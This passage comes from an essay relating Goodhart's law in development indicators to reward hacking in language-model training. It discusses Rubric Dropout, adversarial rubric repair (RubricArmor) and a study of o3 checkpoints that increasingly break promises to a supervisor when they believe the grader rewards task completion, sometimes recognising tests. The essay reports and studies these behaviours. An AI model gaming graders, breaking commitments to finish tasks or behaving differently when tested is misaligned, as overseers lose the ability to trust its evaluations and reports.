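Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for scoring as high as possible. This removes the pressure to push a number to extremes, but the standard can itself become a target. After regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could.

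Several of these costs matter less when the target is for a language model. Officials may resent a lottery or give up on a goal they don't understand, but a training run has no morale to lose. Rubric Dropout takes advantage of this. At each training step, the program ignores a random part of the checklist for each question. It scores all 16 answers to that question on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison between them is fair, and makes a new random choice at the next step. The reward is

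$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps it for that step and 0 if not.

Hiding criteria makes the reward for a trick unreliable. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead of the average on a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, but they have not established that it is the reason.

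They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, again on questions outside the training data.

| Model size (parameters) and subject | Nothing hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
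| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these set-ups, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 when nothing was hidden. The gains in science are more convincing because they are mostly larger and appear at every model size.

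Even in science, dropout only slowed the decline. The largest model peaked near step 200 and then lost 21.5 points with nothing hidden, compared with 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have produced a much better model than the dropout run at step 600, which scored about 53. But finding the peak requires a second judge, and dropout needs no extra judge. Hiding too many criteria also does harm. With 60 per cent hidden, the largest medical model scored 27.7, a little worse than with none hidden.

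Repeated criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has three criteria for the same fact, that the injury is rare in older children. If the program hides each criterion with probability one half, it hides all three together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them as a block raises that to one time in two. Grouping improved scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons the researchers highlight, but in an earlier pair of medical runs it scored 1.1 points lower than hiding criteria separately.

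A reward model has no separate criteria to hide, so the closest equivalent to hiding them is to combine the scores of several reward models. Exploiting the flaws of one model then raises an answer's score less. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Attacking a rubric before training

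Another of Manheim's suggestions is to imagine, before adopting a measure, how people would game it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this for rubrics with a method called RubricArmor. For each question, several language models, or one model in several roles, go through up to seven rounds of attack and repair:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
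2. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and makes the answer much worse.
3. A repairer changes the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the fault and that the repair hasn't damaged valid criteria.

For instance, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An attacker could name Paris, add that it is in Asia, and still pass. The repaired rubric would also check where the answer says the city is.

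The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly by the same model and 74.0 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' method of refining rubrics by comparing good answers. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent, apparently because some repairs then penalised good answers.

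Repair improved the rubrics without making them much longer. In one set of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Kim's argument for adding indicators therefore doesn't apply directly to rubrics, where rewording a vague criterion may help more than adding another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three small models and compared them with models trained on rubrics from four other methods. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers, the 7-billion-parameter model won 39.6 per cent of the time with RubricArmor's rubrics and 40.0 per cent with Zhang and colleagues' rubrics. After a correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6 to 31.9 per cent, so that lead didn't come from longer answers.

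This is only indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers didn't track how often the models exploited their rubrics during training. An attacker may also miss an exploit that a model would find over hundreds of training steps, and a judge could mistakenly add a bad criterion. With either RubricArmor or dropout, a high score on one remaining criterion can still make up for a low score on another, a problem that grouped criteria address.

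Developers could test and repair a reward model in a similar way, by looking for bad answers that it scores highly and adding comparisons in which people reject them. But they would have no faulty sentence to rewrite, and would have to hope that the reward model generalized correctly from the new examples.

### Who may add an item or contest a score?

The people a target affects may notice gaps that its designers missed. The UN gave them more say over the Sustainable Development Goals than over the Millennium Development Goals. A public survey on priorities received more than 7 million responses. In the last five months of 2015, over 400 organisations sent more than 12,000 comments on the proposed indicators.

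Campaigners, academics and companies had a say in the choice of indicators, but not always much influence. Only national statistical offices were members of the group that chose them. At the group's early meetings, the other participants had to present prepared joint statements at the end of each session, so they couldn't air their own disagreements or respond to what they had just heard. Access improved later, and campaigners helped add an indicator on deaths in armed conflict.

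Ordinary people find it harder to contest a figure than to comment on a list. A government can dispute an estimate about its country through official channels, but a family that the figures misrepresent has no similar procedure. South African shack dwellers had to go to court to challenge what their government was doing in the name of the slum target.

People have even less say over the rubrics in the experiments on language models. Other language models wrote most of the training criteria, and the patients who might one day rely on the answers had no part in it. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but the researchers used those mainly for testing. In preference training, raters take part in every comparison but can only choose between the answers they are shown. A rater who notices that the main advice in every answer is buried in the tenth paragraph can't add a rule about it. Bondi,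 Xu and colleagues propose that affected communities define what a system should do for them, which would give people that power.

Participation is better at fixing omissions than at preventing flattery. If a campaigner names a missing item, others can check the list. Adding raters to a preference-based target makes it less dependent on a few people's tastes, but if most people enjoy flattery, more raters will reward it more consistently.

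### Outside and delayed judgements

Someone who has just received a flattering answer is in a bad position to judge it. A developer could ask people outside the conversation to judge the answer, or ask the user again once the consequences are clear.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice flattery that users miss. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' participants rated the flattering AI higher when the conflict was their own, whereas outsiders on the Reddit forum readily told posters that they were wrong. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic update, but its trial users didn't seem to share them. Neither case compared a model trained on users' ratings with one trained on outsiders' ratings, so they show only that the two groups judge differently.

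Outside judges can also catch the faults of a list, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when their panel compared answers without the rubric. Manheim similarly argues that programmers can recognise a colleague's sloppy code even when it looks productive on a simple count, although programmers may then try to win their colleagues' favour instead.

But outsiders know less about the person they are judging for. They may mark down a gentle answer to someone who is grieving because it contains little information. They may also share the user's weakness for confident or well-presented answers.

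Waiting helps when time reveals a fact, such as whether an assistant really booked a ticket, but not when the system has changed what the person wants. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would still approve of them a year later. Delay also slows training, and many useful answers, such as good diet advice, have no clear result for years. Better information may not help either, because a preference can change without any mistake to correct.

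### Models that aim at the grader

All these remedies are less reliable if a model learns to work out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They count anything that scores the model as a grader, including a judge with a rubric or a reward model, so the problem can arise with both lists and preferences.

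The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents, because if they had simply told it what its grader rewarded, it might not have believed them or might have recognised a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did coding tasks that made them choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the work. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

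| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward.

The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content. In 14 coding tests, the researchers set the grader's supposed taste in programming style against that of users or developers. Later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment on another model, gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the ordinary version by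 33 percentage points on average and that of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86.

The beliefs in these experiments were artificial, and the versions of o3 were not the one OpenAI released. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on held-out tests. Højmark and colleagues describe cases in which a model recognised that it was in such a test and sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Hiding the criteria doesn't fully solve this, since a model can guess what most graders would like without knowing the exact list.

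Household surveys are less vulnerable to gaming because whether a child has had three vaccine doses doesn't depend on who checks. A developer can get some of the same protection by checking what a model did, such as whether it booked the ticket. But in the promise experiment, a check that the work was finished would have passed the models that broke their promise in order to finish it.
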